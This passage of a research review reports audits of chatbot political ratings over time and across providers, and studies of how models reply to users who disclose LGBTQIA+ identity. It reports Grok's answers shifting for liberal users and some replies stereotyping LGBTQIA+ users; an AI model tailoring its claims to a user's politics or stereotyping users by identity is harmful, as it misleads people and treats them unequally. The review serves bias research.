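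Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action, which is the noise floor. Different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for two settings of the same Claude model, which were much closer. After 25 days, the Google and Anthropic chatbots differed from their own earlier answers by 0.46 to 0.62 points, so waiting a month usually changed a rating less than switching chatbots did. Mistral's chatbot was the exception. Its answers changed by about 1.0 point, mostly because the company changed its system during the month.

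Vasilyev identified two other changes that users would have seen little or no sign of. Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cut-off date on some days, and its ratings changed on exactly those days. Opus 5 gave much more neutral ratings on five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Such changes are another reason to test all providers at the same time.

Despite these changes, two chatbots gave the same action ratings with opposite signs on the same day in only about 4% of comparisons. All five chatbots rated the Obama and Biden administrations positively on average and both Trump administrations negatively. The providers therefore differed, but the differences were small compared with what the chatbots had in common. Vasilyev did not vary the user, so it is unknown whether a declared Republican would have received different ratings.

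Vasilyev also describes a longer study by Nogueira and colleagues, who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found that the answers shifted slightly to the right, often at the time of a new release, and contained more hedging. This change matters less for one user than the shift in Grok's answers to liberals, but it affects everyone who uses the product.

### Questions about gender and sexuality

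The experiments that vary both the provider and the user have mostly covered different subjects from the LGBTIQ+ queries in the search audit by Rönnback and colleagues. Of Timoneda's topics, abortion is the closest to those queries.

*CompAIssionate Other* (2026) varied the identity that users disclosed in requests for emotional support and tested how six models replied, including whether the replies blamed the user's distress on that identity. Even when the user disclosed no identity, the models' average harm scores ranged widely, from 0.22 to 1.07. Adding that the user was a teacher changed a model's score by at most 0.14. Because an occupation is an uncontroversial detail, this result is weak evidence of how models respond to a user's sexuality or religion.

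*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) used 50 mental-health prompts in each of three versions, in which the user said they were LGBTQIA+, said they were straight, or said neither. None of the prompts led to a refusal. Some replies to LGBTQIA+ users contained stereotyped assumptions or dwelt on identity when the problem had nothing to do with it, while the replies to straight users treated sexuality as irrelevant.

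This evidence concerns how chatbots treat LGBTIQ+ people, not what they say about LGBTIQ+ rights. A chatbot could be equally considerate to every user and still tell conservatives and liberals different things about gender recognition. No published experiment appears to have crossed several providers with several kinds of user on that topic. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large human evaluation of AI responses, includes a suitable question about whether trans athletes should have to compete on teams that match their sex assigned at birth. Researchers could put it into a script like Timoneda's with few other changes.
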